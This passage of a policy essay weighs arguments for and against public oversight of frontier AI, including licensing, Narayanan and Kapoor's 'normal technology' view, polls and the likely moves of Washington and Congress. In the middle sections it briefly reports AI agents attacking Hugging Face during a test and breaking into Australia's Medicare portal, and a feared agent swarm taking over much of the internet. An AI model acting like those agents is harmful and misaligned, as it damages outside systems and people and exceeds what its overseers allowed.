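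Such an agreement may be possible. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that an agreement could begin with just the two countries. But inspectors would have to verify it inside Chinese and American data centres, and neither government has shown much enthusiasm for that. The objection is therefore strong against long delays by one country, but weak against incident reports, audits or better security, which take little time. Better security would also make it harder for China to steal the models.

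Some critics are more afraid of their own government. A state that can decide which models are allowed could favour loyal companies, or keep the most powerful systems for its own police and army. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would centralise control of AI "into a few hands and leave us worse off". He signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse.

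The danger exists even without an AI law, because officials can already suspend a released model, as the export order of June 2026 showed. A dedicated law could require officials to publish their reasons, set a time limit on each order and let the company appeal to a judge. Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to bypass these protections. Leaving the decisions to companies concentrates power too, among a few unelected executives.

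### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), both of Princeton University, object to the premise behind most of these proposals. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic intervention. Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads at a similar pace, society will have time to notice problems and adapt, as it did with earlier technologies.

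Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer can make a model safe in advance. A customer can use a persuasive email to sell shoes or steal passwords, and the request may look the same in both cases. They think the best defences are therefore often outside the model, in email filters, secure software and fraud checks at banks. They favour policies that make society more resilient, and they support some modest regulation, including transparency and incident reporting. They oppose restricting who may build powerful AI because they think it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies and a single line of defence.

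This is the best general case against a power to block training, but it fits ordinary misuse well and the events of 2026 less well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so the slow spread of AI through the economy offered no protection. Research at the companies is also changing much faster than factories did. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July that the models did more of the work there every month and had significantly sped up the company's progress.

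On the other hand, Hugging Face recovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether society will be able to recover from the first really large failure. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who gives this even a 5% chance will probably want a licensing system, in which an official can refuse permission, but someone who finds it far-fetched has good reason to prefer incident reports and better defences.

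### A say for the people who bear the risk

All these arguments are about whether rules would prevent more harm than they cause. Another argument for public oversight is that people who have to bear a serious risk should have a say in whether to take it. This would apply even if every company behaved perfectly.

Suppose a company with an excellent record wants to build a dam above a town. Even if its engineers are better than the town's and have calculated that the dam is safe, the residents could reasonably insist on a vote or a public hearing, because their homes would flood if it failed. Frontier AI puts people in a similar position, and they can't protect themselves by refusing to buy it. For example, an AI agent could steal the records of a hospital patient who has never used a chatbot.

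Several people inside the companies accept that the public should have a say. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, and that they cannot do so if the public lacks information about training and internal use. Prakash Murugesan of Meta wanted the guardrails to come from people "accountable to the public" rather than from any single private entity. OpenAI's proposal for limits also leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

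Unlike Ziegler's 2024 post, the argument gives a reason why the public, and not just the companies, should do the overseeing.

One objection is that people impose risks on each other all the time without asking, for example by driving. But drivers need a licence and must follow speed limits set by elected governments, so driving supports the argument more than it contradicts it. A more serious difficulty is that the people at risk live all over the world. Australians had no vote on OpenAI's agents before one broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and an American law would not give them one.

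The argument also doesn't favour strict rules as such, because it requires only that voters make the decision themselves. Patients waiting for a cure have a stake in faster progress, and voters could weigh the dangers against the benefits and choose to go ahead at full speed.

Americans don't currently seem to want AI developed as fast as possible. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. According to Our World in Data, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll that September were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But neither question involved a trade-off. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a licensing agency, or care much more about the price of electricity when voting.

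### What Washington might do

The White House has so far preferred another pledge. On 29 September 2026 it brought together the leaders of the main AI companies to support an accord on superintelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force. That would be an odd but plausible route to binding rules, since the companies would find it hard to object to duties they had already accepted in public.

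Congress may act first. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said the party would make AI a top priority. Cohen expects the president to veto whatever they pass, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful. She thinks Republicans have seen that inaction hurt them and may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.
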